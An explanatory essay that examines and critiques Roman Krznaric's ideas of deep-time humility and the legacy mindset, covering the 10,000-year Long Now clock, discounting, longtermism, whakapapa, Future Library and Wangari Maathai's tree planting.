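# Roman Krznaric on deep-time humility and the legacy mindset

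## Who is Roman Krznaric, and what does he mean by thinking long-term?

Roman Krznaric is an Australian-born social philosopher who writes for general readers about empathy, history and time. His book *The Good Ancestor* (2020) sets out six ways to think long-term. One is deep-time humility, which means recognising that humanity has existed for a tiny part of the history of the Earth and the universe, and acting with restraint because of it. Another is the legacy mindset, the wish to be remembered well by future people one will never know. He uses "good ancestor" to mean someone whose actions leave later generations better off.

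Roman Krznaric came to the subject from political science. He grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong, studied at Oxford and London, and took a PhD at the University of Essex, according to *About Roman*, the biography on his website. His thesis was about the Guatemalan oligarchy, and he taught politics at Cambridge, Essex and City University in London, according to his Leanpub author page, *Roman Krznaric*. He then gave up university teaching to write. He is now a research fellow at Oxford's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing. In his most recent book, *History for Tomorrow* (2024), he searches the last thousand years for ways to meet present crises.

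Krznaric specialised in democratic government, but he told his interviewer Darmody, in *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, that in all the years he taught it he never once thought of future generations as people without a vote. He now says that rich societies have colonised the future. British settlers treated Australia as *terra nullius*, nobody's land, and he thinks the living treat the coming centuries as *tempus nullius*, nobody's time, where they can leave their carbon and nuclear waste. He has acted on this in a small way by handing his ballot to his children at a UK election, according to the notice for his talk *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?* (2025). The colonial comparison is weak in one respect, because Australia already had people who could and did resist, while the people of 2200 do not exist yet, and which people come to exist depends partly on what the living do.

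### Salk's question

Krznaric is a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco non-profit that began in 1996 and encourages people to think on a scale of 10,000 years. The foundation is building a clock designed to run that long, and it writes years with five digits, so 2020, the year *The Good Ancestor* came out, is 02020. Through the foundation, Krznaric came across a question from Jonas Salk, the virologist who developed the first successful polio vaccine: "Are we being good ancestors?"

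On the podcast Two Pages with MBS (2021), Krznaric said that this was the title of a speech Salk wrote in 1977. Some sources give 1967 instead. The later date seems more likely, though unproven, because Salk began to write at length about human evolution and the prospects of mankind only in the early 1970s, according to *Jonas Salk Papers, 1926-1991*, the UC San Diego Library's guide to his archive.

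The wording also varies, although the five words Krznaric uses are stable. In a post on the foundation's site, *Are we being good ancestors?*, Kelly (2007) passed on a third-hand version that calls this the most important question we "can ask of ourselves". Emerson (2010), in *Long Quotes*, has "must ask ourselves". The Salk Institute's fundraising page, *Be A Good Ancestor*, has no question, only a statement that being good ancestors is "our greatest responsibility".

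Salk's question gave Krznaric a way to approach a problem he had once put aside. His earlier book *Empathy* left out people not yet born because he found the subject almost too difficult. Some years later, he stood with his eyes shut in a field in south-west England, at a workshop about time. The organisers had asked everyone to picture a young person they loved, and he chose his ten-year-old daughter. He took a step forward and imagined her thirty years older. He took another and imagined her ninetieth birthday party, where she was about to make a speech when she noticed a photograph of her dead father and decided to tell the guests what he had left to her and her world. Each participant then wrote down the speech their own young person would give.

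Krznaric told Two Pages with MBS that the exercise still makes his hair stand on end. It also led him to calculate that his daughter could be alive in 2100, at 92, which made that year "an intimate family fact". The exercise connected him to the future through one person he loved, but in his book he asks readers to extend their concern to strangers.

### A hundred years as the minimum

While researching the book, Krznaric talked to dozens of experts, including psychologists, economists, investors and public officials. In a 2020 essay for the Long Now Foundation, he complained that they all wanted more long-term thinking but few could tell him what it was, a problem he called "a conceptual emergency". They could not say how it works, how far ahead it extends, or what would make it normal.

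Krznaric dislikes discounting, the rule economists use to value benefits in the distant future. A benefit of size B that arrives in t years counts today as B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, £100 due in ten years counts as about £74, and £100 due in a hundred years as about £5. The management scholar Logan (2022), in *Book review*, reports that Krznaric sees discounting as a weapon of "intergenerational oppression" disguised as a rational method.

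That charge is stronger against one reason for discounting than against the other. The first reason is impatience, a preference for sooner over later, which is hard to defend when the earlier and later benefits go to different people. The second is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do them less good. That argument is respectable, but it depends on continued growth, and Krznaric counts the pursuit of endless growth among the causes of the trouble. So some of the experts perhaps had more of an answer than he suggests, though one he rejects.

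Krznaric proposes a hundred years as the minimum for long-term thinking. Companies that talk about the long term, he writes, rarely mean more than a decade. He chose a hundred years because it is about the length of a long human life. Anyone who thinks that far ahead has to think past their own death, about a future they can influence but will not see.

Krznaric's reason for choosing a hundred years is better than the number itself. He wants people to think beyond their own lifetimes, and a century is long enough to outlast nearly every adult alive today. But a fifty-year-old will probably die within thirty or forty years, while a baby born this year may well live to a hundred.

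He does not apply the hundred-year threshold consistently to his examples either. He likes to tell energy executives about Dong, the Danish state oil and gas company. As he tells it, in about 2008 Dong made 85 per cent of its energy from fossil fuels and 15 per cent from renewables, and gave itself thirty years to reverse those shares. It did so in ten, and renamed itself Ørsted in 2017. Krznaric counts this as planning beyond one's own time because thirty years is longer than a chief executive's career. The example illustrates patience in business well, but a thirty-year plan is seventy years short of his threshold.

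### The tug of war for time

Short-termism is the habit of deciding by near results and neglecting later ones. Krznaric pictures the struggle against it as a tug of war, with six drivers of short-termism on one end of the rope and six ways to think long on the other. Logan sets them out in pairs:

| Driver of short-termism | Way to think long |
|---|---|
| Tyranny of the clock: life has kept speeding up since the Middle Ages | Deep-time humility: humanity is an eyeblink in cosmic time |
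| Digital distraction: technology captures attention | Legacy mindset: try to earn the good opinion of posterity |
| Political presentism: politicians see no further than the next election | Intergenerational justice: consider the seventh generation ahead |
| Speculative capitalism: markets swing between boom and bust | Cathedral thinking: plan projects that outlast a human life |
| Networked uncertainty: risks spread quickly around the world | Holistic forecasting: imagine several paths for civilisation |
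| Perpetual progress: economies chase endless growth | Transcendent goal: thrive within the limits of one planet |

Clock time makes deep-time humility harder. Krznaric writes that most clocks had minute hands by 1700 and that second hands were standard by 1800, and each refinement divided working life into smaller pieces. Deep time is so long that a century barely registers. He told Darmody that European geologists grasped how old the Earth is just as the Industrial Revolution was picking up speed, and that clock time came to dominate.

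Krznaric sets the legacy mindset against digital distraction, which he describes as an addiction to clicks and scrolls that keeps people in the present minute. His remedy is to ask what people not yet born will think of you. This pairing is looser, since in the same conversation he said that the iPhone had beaten the geologist's hammer, which sets digital distraction against deep time instead. It probably does no harm to treat all six ways as general tools and the pairs as an aid to memory.

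A more serious difficulty is that most of the drivers are institutions or technologies, such as elections and financial markets, while the six ways are mostly habits of mind. Krznaric calls them a "cognitive toolkit" and says they are not a blueprint for a new political or economic system. But he also told Two Pages with MBS that many politicians and chief executives would like to look further ahead, and that voters, shareholders and investors keep pulling them back. This suggests that how powerful people think is often not the problem. If so, a minister who thinks in deep time would still have to win the next election. In the last part of the book, Krznaric responds by describing "time rebels", people who try to build the six ways into institutions, for instance through citizens' assemblies. On this view, the six ways are a first step, and most of the work is changing institutions.

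Krznaric also admits that a long horizon does not guarantee good intentions. Hitler wanted a Reich that would last a thousand years, and Gus Levy, who once ran the investment bank Goldman Sachs, boasted that his firm was greedy for the long term. Krznaric therefore says that cathedral thinking needs guidance from some of the other ways of thinking long-term, above all intergenerational justice. He distinguishes this justice, which concerns what we owe future people whether or not they remember us, from legacy, which concerns how they will remember us.

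Krznaric bases his case for justice partly on numbers. He borrows the writer Richard Fisher's calculation that about 100 billion people have lived and died in the past 50,000 years and that 6.75 trillion will be born in the next 50,000. The second figure assumes that this century's rate of 135 million births a year will continue for all that time, which nobody can know. But the argument holds even with a much smaller total, since the next thousand years alone would bring 135 billion births at that rate, compared with the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote.

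Krznaric also describes the tug of war within a single mind, between a "marshmallow brain" drawn to immediate rewards and an "acorn brain" that can plan and plant for later. The first name refers to a well-known psychology experiment in which a child could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. The two brains are his own simplified metaphor for two tendencies, not parts of the anatomy. They also combine waiting for one's own reward with providing for others, which may have little to do with each other. The child who waits gets the second marshmallow, whereas someone who plants an oak at seventy does it for other people. The opening lines of his essay present saving for a pension and planting an acorn for posterity as feats of the same imagination, but only planting the acorn requires generosity.

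Krznaric thinks technology can both shorten and lengthen people's horizons. Phones shorten them, but when Darmody remarked that Salk's phrase had taken decades to catch on, Krznaric named new technology among the things that had lately lengthened them, because AI and genetically engineered pandemics pose long-term risks. He also named climate science and a growing awareness of how long the racism of the slavery era has lasted. His 2020 essay cites lethal autonomous weapons under AI control as a reason why long-term thinking is urgent. *History for Tomorrow* has a chapter on AI, which the book blog Resident Judge summarises in *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric* (2025). Krznaric compares AI with financial capitalism, because each grows into a system so large and connected that a failure in one part spreads to others. This is close to what he called networked uncertainty four years earlier.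 He looks to co-operatives and mutual aid societies for other ways to own the technology, and concedes that the industry's present ownership will be hard to break. His talk at the DLD conference in Munich in 2025 was about legacy. At the same conference in 2026, according to DLD's *Roman Krznaric*, he argued that history is a greater untapped resource than technology. He told Palomeque (2026), in *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento*, that AI is one of several things now coming at us too fast, and that a driver needs the rear-view mirror as well as the road ahead.

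In both books, Krznaric usually argues by moving from a present worry to an encouraging case from another time or place. The historian Peter McPhee, in *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?*, admires the range of *History for Tomorrow* and finds most of its cases convincing, but he calls many of them highly selective. For example, Krznaric credits Finland's equality to the political strength of its women and leaves out its forests and mines. He also praises an Irish citizens' assembly for its radical conclusions on biodiversity, though he played a major part in briefing its members. The same caution applies to the sewers and seed vaults that illustrate the six ways to think long. They show that people can plan for strangers a century off, but because all of them have worked, at least so far, they don't show how often such plans fail.

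## What is deep-time humility, and what is the 10,000-year clock for?

Deep-time humility depends on seeing how briefly humans have existed within deep time, the millions and billions of years of the Earth's and the universe's history. Krznaric illustrates this with an image from the American writer John McPhee, whom he credits with coining "deep time" in 1980. McPhee uses the old English yard, the distance from the king's nose to the fingertips of his outstretched arm, to represent the whole history of the Earth. One stroke of a nail file on the king's middle finger would remove all of human history.

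The arithmetic supports McPhee. A yard is 914 mm and the Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, so each millimetre represents roughly five million years.

| Span | Years | Length on the king's arm |
|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 3.8 billion | 765 mm |
| Human beings | 200,000 | 0.04 mm |
| The planned life of the Long Now clock | 10,000 | 0.002 mm |
| Industrial society | 200 | 0.00004 mm |

A human hair is about 0.07 mm thick, so on this scale the whole history of our species fits within the width of one. Krznaric also wants people to think about the future. The Sun has five or six billion years left, which would take up more than another yard, and he expects any creatures that see it die to be as different from us as we are from the first bacteria.

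### How the Earth became old

European scholars once estimated the Earth's age by counting back through the generations in the Bible, and they arrived at about 6,000 years. Zielinski recounts in *Deep Time* that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould blamed Christianity for this short chronology. James Hutton, a Scottish farmer and geologist, broke with it in 1785 by proposing that rocks repeatedly wear away, settle on the seabed as sediment, harden and rise again. Three years later, at Siccar Point on the coast east of Edinburgh, he found gently sloping red sandstone lying across the eroded ends of older beds that stood almost upright. The older rock must have formed, tilted and eroded before the sandstone settled on top, which would have taken far longer than 6,000 years. Hutton gave no figure for the Earth's age, but in the 1950s physicists and chemists measured radioactive decay and arrived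 at about 4.5 billion years.

Krznaric thinks deep time lost out to the industrial clock, which his book follows down to the microseconds of financial trading, according to the RIBA Journal. But the two may not have been opposed. William Smith, who published the first geological map of England and Wales in 1815, learned his trade surveying coal mines and canals. Early geology helped supply the factories with coal, and people who knew how old a coal seam was still mined it.

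### From a short past to a duty of restraint

Krznaric draws a moral conclusion from these proportions, both in his 2020 essay and in an interview the same year, FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*. The argument has four steps:

1. Human beings have existed for a tiny part of the history of life.
2. The living world took billions of years to evolve.
3. In about two centuries we have put it in danger.
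4. So we have no right to carry on like this, and we owe restraint to the people and other species still to come.

The fact that humans have existed only briefly gives the argument very little support, although it comes first and sounds like the foundation. Humanity would have no more right to wreck the oceans if it were three billion years old. Wrecking the living world would also still be wrong if life had appeared only last year and could never arise again.

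Smallness alone could just as easily lead to indifference. If we are 0.04 mm of a yard, perhaps nothing we do matters, including the damage we cause. In *The Absurd*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1971) shows that this doesn't follow either. People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that, if so, nothing about the world in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will no longer matter then. He also suggests that living longer wouldn't help, because a life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever.

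In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) separates a thing's value from its significance. A pain is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a small one. Significance is the attention a thing deserves when everything else of value is considered, so it can shrink while the value stays the same. An accident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire. On this account, other valuable things could make humanity insignificant, but empty space and empty time could not. The philosopher Nick Hughes argues in the Irish Times article *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?* that if we are alone, we are massively significant. That conclusion fits poorly with the word "humility", but it strengthens the case for restraint, since the Earth might then hold everything of value there is.

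Krznaric's moral argument rests on the claim that the living world is old and hard to replace. Even in that claim, age matters mostly as a sign of how long a replacement would take. Hardly anyone objects to the campaign to wipe out the Guinea worm, although it is a product of the same 3.8 billion years of evolution.

Deep time is also a problem for this claim, because life does eventually recover. After the worst mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, ecosystems may have needed as much as ten million years to recover, which is 2 mm on the king's arm. Someone who judged by that scale could be indifferent to another one. We can see that ten million years is a terrible loss only if we measure it in human lives, as 400,000 generations.

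Humanity's short history is still relevant to the argument in one way, as a reminder of our inexperience. We have run an industrial economy for only two hundred years and know little about how the planet will respond to it. Krznaric reasons this way about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He told the FUTURES Podcast that nobody can practise on a spare planet first, and that an experiment that stopped the Asian monsoon could kill billions. Our inexperience is probably the best reason to talk of humility, but it doesn't settle what to do, because letting the planet warm is also an untried experiment.

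### The same future, a different conclusion

Longtermism is the view, held by the philosopher William MacAskill and others, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists start from the same stretch of time and conclude that the present matters enormously. If trillions of people may live after us, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could prevent those lives, then the few billion people now alive have extraordinary power. In *On Being a Good Ancestor*, the critic Phil Christman (2022) reports that MacAskill also accepts that a huge population of barely happy people would be better than a small population of very happy ones. Anyone who believes that would see an empty future as an enormous loss.

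Krznaric also counts future people in the trillions, and he agrees that the living can do them great harm. But he wants humanity first to learn to live within the limits of one planet, by cutting timber no faster than it grows back and producing no more waste than the Earth can absorb. He cites an estimate that we use about 1.6 Earths' worth of resources a year. Making Mars habitable could take centuries, if it is possible at all. He also thinks that people who plan to leave a planet will take less care of it, though he offers no evidence for this. He doesn't rule Mars out, and compares himself to a mountaineer who puts the base camp in order before trying the summit.

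Deep time supports Krznaric's view that we should learn to look after Earth before settling other worlds. If humanity has billions of years, it loses almost nothing by waiting a thousand years to settle them. A longtermist can reply that disaster might strike during the wait, and that a second settlement would be insurance. But a settlement would protect us only once it could survive without supplies from Earth, and if that takes centuries, people will have to keep Earth safe for centuries anyway.

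In practice the two sides overlap. MacAskill wants coal left in the ground, partly so that the survivors of a collapse would have fuel for a second industrial revolution. Christman agrees with the conclusion but finds the reasoning needlessly roundabout. He distrusts grand plans for posterity because they so often have the opposite of their intended effect. He thinks we should take responsibility for what we do without treating the future as our problem to solve, and he is baffled that Krznaric admires the 10,000-year clock.

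### A clock inside a mountain

Danny Hillis, an inventor who built some of the fastest computers of the 1980s, published his idea for the clock in *Wired* magazine in 1995, and the Long Now Foundation grew up around it. Alexander Rose, who managed the project, says in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* (2019) that Hillis felt the future had been shrinking by one year per year all his life, because nobody thought past 2000. He imagined a clock that would tick once a year, bong once a century and send out a cuckoo once a millennium. The first prototype, now in London's Science Museum, had to be ready for midnight on 31 December 1999. At eight that evening its builders found that one dial would turn the wrong way, and they raced across the Golden Gate Bridge to make a new shaft.

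The full-sized clock stands in a 500-foot shaft inside a mountain in West Texas. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, provided the mountain and the money. The temperature difference between day and night powers the clock. Sunlight enters through a sapphire window at the summit and heats a chamber of air, which moves a graphite cylinder that winds the clock. According to the Long Now Foundation, this system can keep the pendulum going for 500 years with nobody there.

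All mechanical clocks drift, so this one corrects itself by the Sun. Hillis explains in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* that around the summer solstice, a beam of noon sunlight shines down the shaft and heats a trigger that resets the timing. Noon by the Sun can differ from noon by the clock by about fifteen minutes, mainly because the Earth's axis is tilted and its orbit is not a perfect circle. A specially shaped piece of metal, the Equation of Time Cam, corrects for this difference and for slow changes in the Earth's motion over the 10,000 years.

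Showing the time takes more energy than keeping it, so the dials stay where the last visitor left them until the next visitor turns a wheel to bring them up to date. Visitors can also wind the chimes, which the musician Brian Eno helped to design, so that ten bells ring in a new order each time. Ten bells have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. At one a day these would run out after about 9,935 years, just short of 10,000, but the bells will mostly ring only when a visitor winds them, so the orders should last longer.

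The builders chose ceramic bearings, which need no oil, because metal parts that barely move for centuries can fuse together. They worry more that people will scrap the clock for parts if it seems unimportant, or destroy it as a symbol if it becomes important. Rose calls the machine the easy project and an institution to look after it the difficult one, since no institution has ever lasted 10,000 years. Hillis wrote in 2024 that the Long Now Foundation will not own or maintain the Texas clock, but did not say who will.

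The bells first rang inside the mountain in 2022. Hillis expected the clock to be fully operational within a few years of 2024, but there were no arrangements yet for visits. Engineers were still assembling it in June 2026, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Годинник на 10 000 років* (2026). Bezos announced $42 million for the clock in 2011. Burke's *Constructing the Clock of the Long Now* (2026), in an Australian engineering magazine, gives $57 million, though that may be the same sum in Australian dollars. Hillis says nobody knows the final cost.

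### Is a symbol enough?

Hillis calls the clock primarily a work of imagination. He argues that the pyramids make people think about the distant past, but that no such object exists for the distant future. He hopes the clock will do for time what photographs of the whole Earth did for the environment. He chose 10,000 years because civilisation is about that old, which puts us in the middle of the story. Rose says that if he dug into a mountain and found an ancient clock still ticking, he would want to feel that its builders had cared about him. Krznaric told the FUTURES Podcast that the clock is "a secular altarpiece to a long-term thinking civilisation".

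Ten thousand years is hardly deep time by the standard of McPhee's yard. The clock measures the span of human civilisation, past and future. Skrimshire (2019), in *Deep Time and Secular Time*, objects that the long view behind the clock reinforces a human-centred outlook.

The philosopher Graeme A. Forbes, writing in The Conversation, thinks that 10,000 years is far too long. He accepts that the clock is a symbol with a good aim, and he would welcome more thinking in decades and centuries. But he expects that thinking in millennia would make railways, pensions and whole countries seem unimportant, which would leave people paralysed. He quotes Nagel's warning that someone who sees himself as a temporary bubble in the universal soup comes close to indifference. In *The Absurd*, however, Nagel describes people who take the long view and then return to their lives much as before, with a little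 more irony. Experiments on awe and feeling small could test which reaction is more common.

Some present decisions do need the longer span. In *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*, the anthropologist Vincent Ialenti describes the 32 months he spent with Finnish experts planning a nuclear waste store about 1,500 feet underground. They had to forecast ice ages and earthquakes over tens or even hundreds of thousands of years. For most politics, Forbes is probably right, and Krznaric seems to agree, since he asked British MPs to think thirty or fifty years ahead when he briefed them.

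Other critics object to the man paying for the clock. In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, Michelle Bastian coined "chronowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for displays of long-term thinking that hide a failure to act on it. She has also contrasted the clock in the mountain with the "clock of Amazon", the pace of one-click orders and hurried warehouse shifts. According to the University of Oslo, Krznaric calls the problem "longwashing".

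Ialenti defends the clock without quite praising it. He points out that cathedrals and pyramids also had privileged patrons and still fascinate people. He also notes that Bezos's $42 million is well under the $105 million budget of *The Smurfs 2*. Above all, he asks for patience, because nobody can know what people will make of the clock in 5,000 years. In 1599 the playwright Samuel Daniel called Stonehenge a "huge dumb heape", Isaac Newton later connected it with Solomon's temple, and today it is a World Heritage Site.

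The comparison with the film shows that the clock is inexpensive for what it is, but not that it works. The appeal to patience is harder to answer, because it leaves no way for the clock to fail. Long Now members told Ialenti that the clock was working even when it provoked hostile articles, since the critics were at least thinking about what one generation leaves to another. If praise and scorn both count as success, neither is evidence that the clock works. Hillis offers as evidence that people often tell him the clock has made them take 10,000 years seriously. That is encouraging, but he doesn't say what any of them did next.

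### Old trees and a chalk horse

Krznaric suggests other ways to get a sense of deep time. One is Memory of Mankind, an archive that the Austrian artist Martin Kunze is storing on ceramic tablets in a salt mine. Kunze is planning for a million years, according to the RIBA Journal. That is 0.2 mm on the king's arm, but five times as long as our species has existed. Another is to spend time with very old living things, such as the bristlecone pines of the American West, some of which are almost 5,000 years old. Rose likes the remark that a bristlecone just takes a very long time to die. Many of the oldest have only one strip of bark and a few sprigs of needles left.

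Krznaric has also joined a group from Long Now London to help maintain the Uffington White Horse, a figure about 3,000 years old on a hillside in Oxfordshire. Each year volunteers weed it and hammer in fresh chalk. Without this work the horse would disappear within a few decades, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Why I help Long Now London maintain a 3000 year old geoglyph*. Hillis designed his clock to need as little care as possible, whereas the horse has lasted because it needs constant care and people have kept providing it through invasions, plagues and civil war, with no single institution in charge. The horse can be maintained with hammers and chalk, and it may be the better answer to Rose's difficult project.

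Krznaric admits that deep-time art has so far not overcome the short-termism of the factory clock and the iPhone. He told the FUTURES Podcast that artists have made it for two hundred years, ever since geologists announced that the Earth was old, and were already painting the ichthyosaurs of Lyme Bay in the 1830s. He contrasts it with the 1788 poster that showed how slaves could be packed into the ship *Brookes* and Lewis Hine's photographs of American children at work in mills and glass factories, both of which helped to change the law. Unlike a painting of an ichthyosaur, they showed people a particular cruelty that a legislature could ban.

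## What is the legacy mindset, and how does it differ from wanting to be famous?

In his 2020 essay, Krznaric divides the people who came before us into good ancestors and "bad ancestors". The good ones planted the first crops, built the cities and made the medical discoveries we still rely on. The bad ones left us the racism of the colonial and slavery eras, which he sees in today's criminal justice systems. They also left us economies addicted to carbon, he told the FUTURES Podcast. So he asks what we will pass on and how we want posterity to remember us.

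His rule of thumb applies the Golden Rule across generations, asking us to treat future generations as we would have wanted past generations to treat us. The rule works better for judging actions than people, because the same ancestors often left both benefits and harms. Burning coal in the Victorian era started to warm the climate, but it also powered the industry that built many of the cities he is grateful for. We would probably have wanted the Victorians to burn some coal and to stop once they understood the damage. By that standard we are doing worse than they did, because we understand the damage and still burn coal.

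### The oligarch, the aristocrat and the refugee

Krznaric distinguishes three kinds of legacy. An egoistic legacy is for one's own name; his example is a Russian oligarch who wants an art gallery wing named after him. A familial legacy is something left to one's own children, such as a house, money, a language or a religion. A transcendent legacy is for "the universal strangers of the future", people we will never know. The legacy mindset is the wish to be remembered well by those strangers.

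The oligarch also wants strangers to remember him, so the legacy mindset differs from wanting fame mostly in the desire to be remembered well. That requires leaving people better off, while fame only requires being known. Krznaric also tends to say "we" where the oligarch would say "I". In The Investor's Podcast interview *Being a Good Ancestor and Thinking Long-Term* (2020), he asked how future generations will judge us for what we did to their lives. People can think well of a whole generation without knowing the name of anyone in it.

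The three kinds of legacy mix up who gets the credit with who benefits. The gallery wing bears the oligarch's name, but strangers may enjoy its paintings for a century, while a family house shelters a handful of relatives. Judged by results, the oligarch could easily do more good than a devoted father, so Krznaric's complaint must be about motive. But wanting strangers to think well of you is also a concern for your own reputation, and in that respect is closer to the oligarch's motive than to the father's.

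Krznaric is also inconsistent about families. He told Two Pages with MBS that he had feared long-term thinking was a luxury for comfortable people, until he noticed that some of the richest people he met did the least of it. He contrasts an imagined British aristocrat, who cares only about handing on the manor house, with a refugee crossing the Mediterranean with a child in their arms, who risks everything for a better life decades later. Krznaric's own father went from Poland to Australia as a refugee. The contrast is moving, but the aristocrat and the refugee are both providing for their own children, though the refugee has far more need to. A family legacy can still be admirable, and Krznaric argues only that a good ancestor goes further than providing for their family.

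### Whakapapa, a sealed library and 40 million trees

Krznaric offers three models of the wider kind of legacy. One comes from the Māori idea of whakapapa, usually translated as "genealogy", which he describes as a lifeline connecting each person with the past, the present and the future. He says that a light happens to be shining on the present, and that we need to widen it to see that the dead, the living and the unborn are all in the room.

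The philosopher Krushil Watene gives a fuller account of *whakapapa* in *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*. The word literally means "to place in layers", and the relatives in these layers include animals, plants, rivers, land, and even knowledge and practices, as well as people. The Māori word *whenua* means both land and placenta, and the customary question to someone you have just met can translate as "who are your waters?"

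Krznaric's summary also leaves out what the relationships require of people. Watene connects whakapapa with guardianship, which can require people to give things up in the present. A community may declare a *rāhui*, a temporary restriction, and close a fishing ground until the fish recover. Te Kawerau ā Maki, a tribal community near Auckland, restricted access to the Waitākere forest to slow a disease that was killing its kauri trees. Whakapapa also helps people trace how past and present injustice damaged relationships, so that they can repair them. Krznaric does praise New Zealand for making a river a legal person, but he discusses that under the heading of rights.

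The fuller account of whakapapa counts all human beings as relatives, which makes it an odd model for caring about strangers. In Krznaric's terms, it looks like a familial legacy with a very large family. Watene also disagrees with the common picture of future people as powerless. She points out that our descendants have power over us, because how we will be remembered and our hopes for a world we will not see both depend on them.

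Another of his models is Future Library, an artwork by the Scottish artist Katie Paterson. It began in 2014 with a thousand saplings in a forest outside Oslo. Each year a trust invites a writer to hand over a manuscript, which nobody may read until 2114. The trees will then provide the paper to print the whole collection. Margaret Atwood contributed the first manuscript, knowing she would never meet a reader of her book.

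The project is still going well after twelve years. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes the latest ceremony, where the novelists Amitav Ghosh and Tommy Orange handed over their manuscripts in the forest. Each manuscript went into a drawer with an alarm in the Silent Room, a small chamber in an Oslo public library. The room's builders used wood from the trees cleared for the saplings. The city has signed a contract to look after the forest and the room until 2114.

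An author gets no reviews or sales from a sealed manuscript, which makes it a purer gift than most books. But the authors do get some attention at once, and Krznaric himself describes them as famous. Ghosh called his manuscript "Letter to My Grandson". His grandson was born in 2025 and would be 89 when it comes out, so this is a family legacy that strangers will also read.

Much of the credit belongs to the less well-known producer, Anne Beate Hovind, who has spent fifteen years on permits, funding and persuading politicians. When graffiti appeared on the walls of the Silent Room, she came to clean it off with a sponge and a bucket. Readers in 2114 will probably know of Atwood but may well not have heard of Hovind.

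Krznaric's remaining model is Wangari Maathai, the first African woman to win the Nobel Peace Prize, who founded the Green Belt Movement in Kenya in 1977. He writes that by her death in 2011, the movement had trained more than 25,000 women in forestry and planted 40 million trees. That is over a million trees a year, or about 1,600 for every woman trained, though the total is for trees planted, not trees still standing.

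Maathai is his best example, because a tree holds the soil in place whether or not anyone knows who planted it. It also gives shade and firewood within the planter's lifetime, so the women did not have to choose between helping their neighbours and helping future generations. Her example is less dramatic than a book sealed for a century, but a project that also helps the living probably has a better chance of lasting.

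### The ninetieth birthday party

Krznaric teaches the legacy mindset with the same exercise that helped start him on the book, in which he imagined his daughter's speech about her dead father. He was still leading a guided exercise on the subject in London in 2026, according to the event notice, Solutions House's *What Will Be Your Legacy?* (2026). When he describes the exercise himself, he often gives it a different ending. The version he told Darmody and The Investor's Podcast follows the workshop as far as the ninetieth birthday party, where you walk to the window and look at the world outside. In place of the speech, someone puts his daughter's first great-grandchild in her arms, and you ask what this child will need to survive and thrive.

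The last step should extend your concern from your family to strangers. When Krznaric imagined the party, he noticed that his daughter depended on the people around her, and on air, food and water. He concluded that if he really cared about her, he had to care about all children and the world they will live in.

That is only partly right. All children have to share the same climate, but a rich parent can buy a house on high ground. The aristocrat could do this exercise sincerely and come away wanting a better flood wall around the manor. Many of the world's children will also have no effect on his heir's life.

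A better argument starts from the baby's ancestry. A child normally has sixteen great-great-grandparents. Krznaric and his partner would be two of them, and the other fourteen are probably strangers to him now. By the seventh generation he would be one of 128 ancestors. Anyone who wants to provide for descendants that distant has to hope that many other families do well too.

Krznaric did not tell Two Pages who ran his original workshop, but the exercise closely resembles *Human Layers*, by Ella Saltmarshe and Hannah Smith of The Long Time Project, the organisation behind the Long Time Academy. The script credits the deep ecologist Joanna Macy as its inspiration. Participants step back to picture an older person they feel warmly towards at forty, then step back again to that person's ninth birthday, perhaps in the 1920s or 1930s. They return to the present and step forward through the life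 of a child they know, to a ninetieth birthday in about 2095 or 2105. A framed picture of the participant stands on the table. The ninety-year-old raises a glass and thanks the participant for something that made the world better, and the participant has to think what it was.

The version in Krznaric's book is similar. It also starts with past generations, according to the RIBA Journal, and it ends with the reader writing the birthday speech. The family party does not seem to come from Macy. In a practice published by the Work That Reconnects Network, one person in each pair plays a human of the seventh generation with things to say and ask. In the instructions, "ancestor" means everyone in the preceding generations. In *Letter From the Future* (Macy and Brown, 2014), participants write as someone living one or two hundred years from now. Neither exercise needs a family tie, so both begin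 with the strangers Krznaric is trying to reach.

Krznaric uses both endings of the birthday party to teach the same mindset, but they encourage different wishes. The ending with the speech and the toast encourages the wish to be remembered well. You are the subject, and the guests assume you did something worth celebrating, so nobody complains about carbon emissions. The ending with the baby encourages the wish to do good. You have been dead for decades, nobody mentions you, and the only question is what the child needs.

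### What if nobody remembers?

The people who do the most good are often forgotten. Luke Robert Mason, who hosts the FUTURES Podcast, suggested to Krznaric that we celebrate the builders of cathedrals but forget the builders of sewers. In reply, Krznaric praised Joseph Bazalgette, the engineer behind London's Victorian sewers, who made them twice as big as the city then needed. Most Londoners who use those sewers every day could not name Bazalgette, let alone the workers who dug them. Cathedral builders are hardly better remembered. The citizens of Ulm in Germany began paying for their own great church in 1377, it was finished in 1890, and almost all of them are forgotten.

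People's opinions of the dead also change. Krznaric told Darmody that he had sat in the streets of Oxford to demand the removal of a statue of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and imperialist. Rhodes left money for scholarships that have brought strangers to Oxford for more than a century, and for much of that time many people there thought well of him. Krznaric thinks they were wrong. If being remembered well were enough to make someone a good ancestor, Rhodes would have been one until public opinion turned.

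So the wish to be remembered makes more sense as a motive than as the aim. Krznaric's wording does not settle the matter, since he writes that we should "aim to be remembered well". According to Van Marle in *Reflections on The Good Ancestor*, his book puts both legacy and intergenerational justice under caring about the future. But he keeps the two separate, which helps because the wish to leave a legacy can then be seen as a motive for doing what justice requires.

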